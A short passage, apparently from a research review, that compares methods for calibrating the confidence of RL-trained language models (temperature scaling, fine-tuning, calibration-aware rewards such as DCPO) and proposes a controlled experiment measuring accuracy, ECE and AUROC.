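
Researchers have compared some of these remedies directly. Two studies tested temperature scaling against CFT on the same four model families and reached conflicting results. Yaldiz and colleagues tested isotonic regression alongside supervised fine-tuning on GRPO models. Luo and colleagues compared Dual-Align with a temperature fitted on labeled data, and Ma and colleagues compared DCPO with RLCR.

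None of these studies tests supervised fine-tuning after RL against a calibration-aware reward. The two approaches have mostly corrected different kinds of confidence on different tasks, so we can't tell which is better by comparing their ECEs. A fair test would train one copy of a model with ordinary GRPO and another with DCPO, then apply temperature scaling and self-evaluation fine-tuning to separate copies of the GRPO version. Measuring accuracy, ECE and AUROC on familiar and new tasks would show whether fine-tuning improves enough on temperature scaling, which fits only one number, to justify changing the model's weights.
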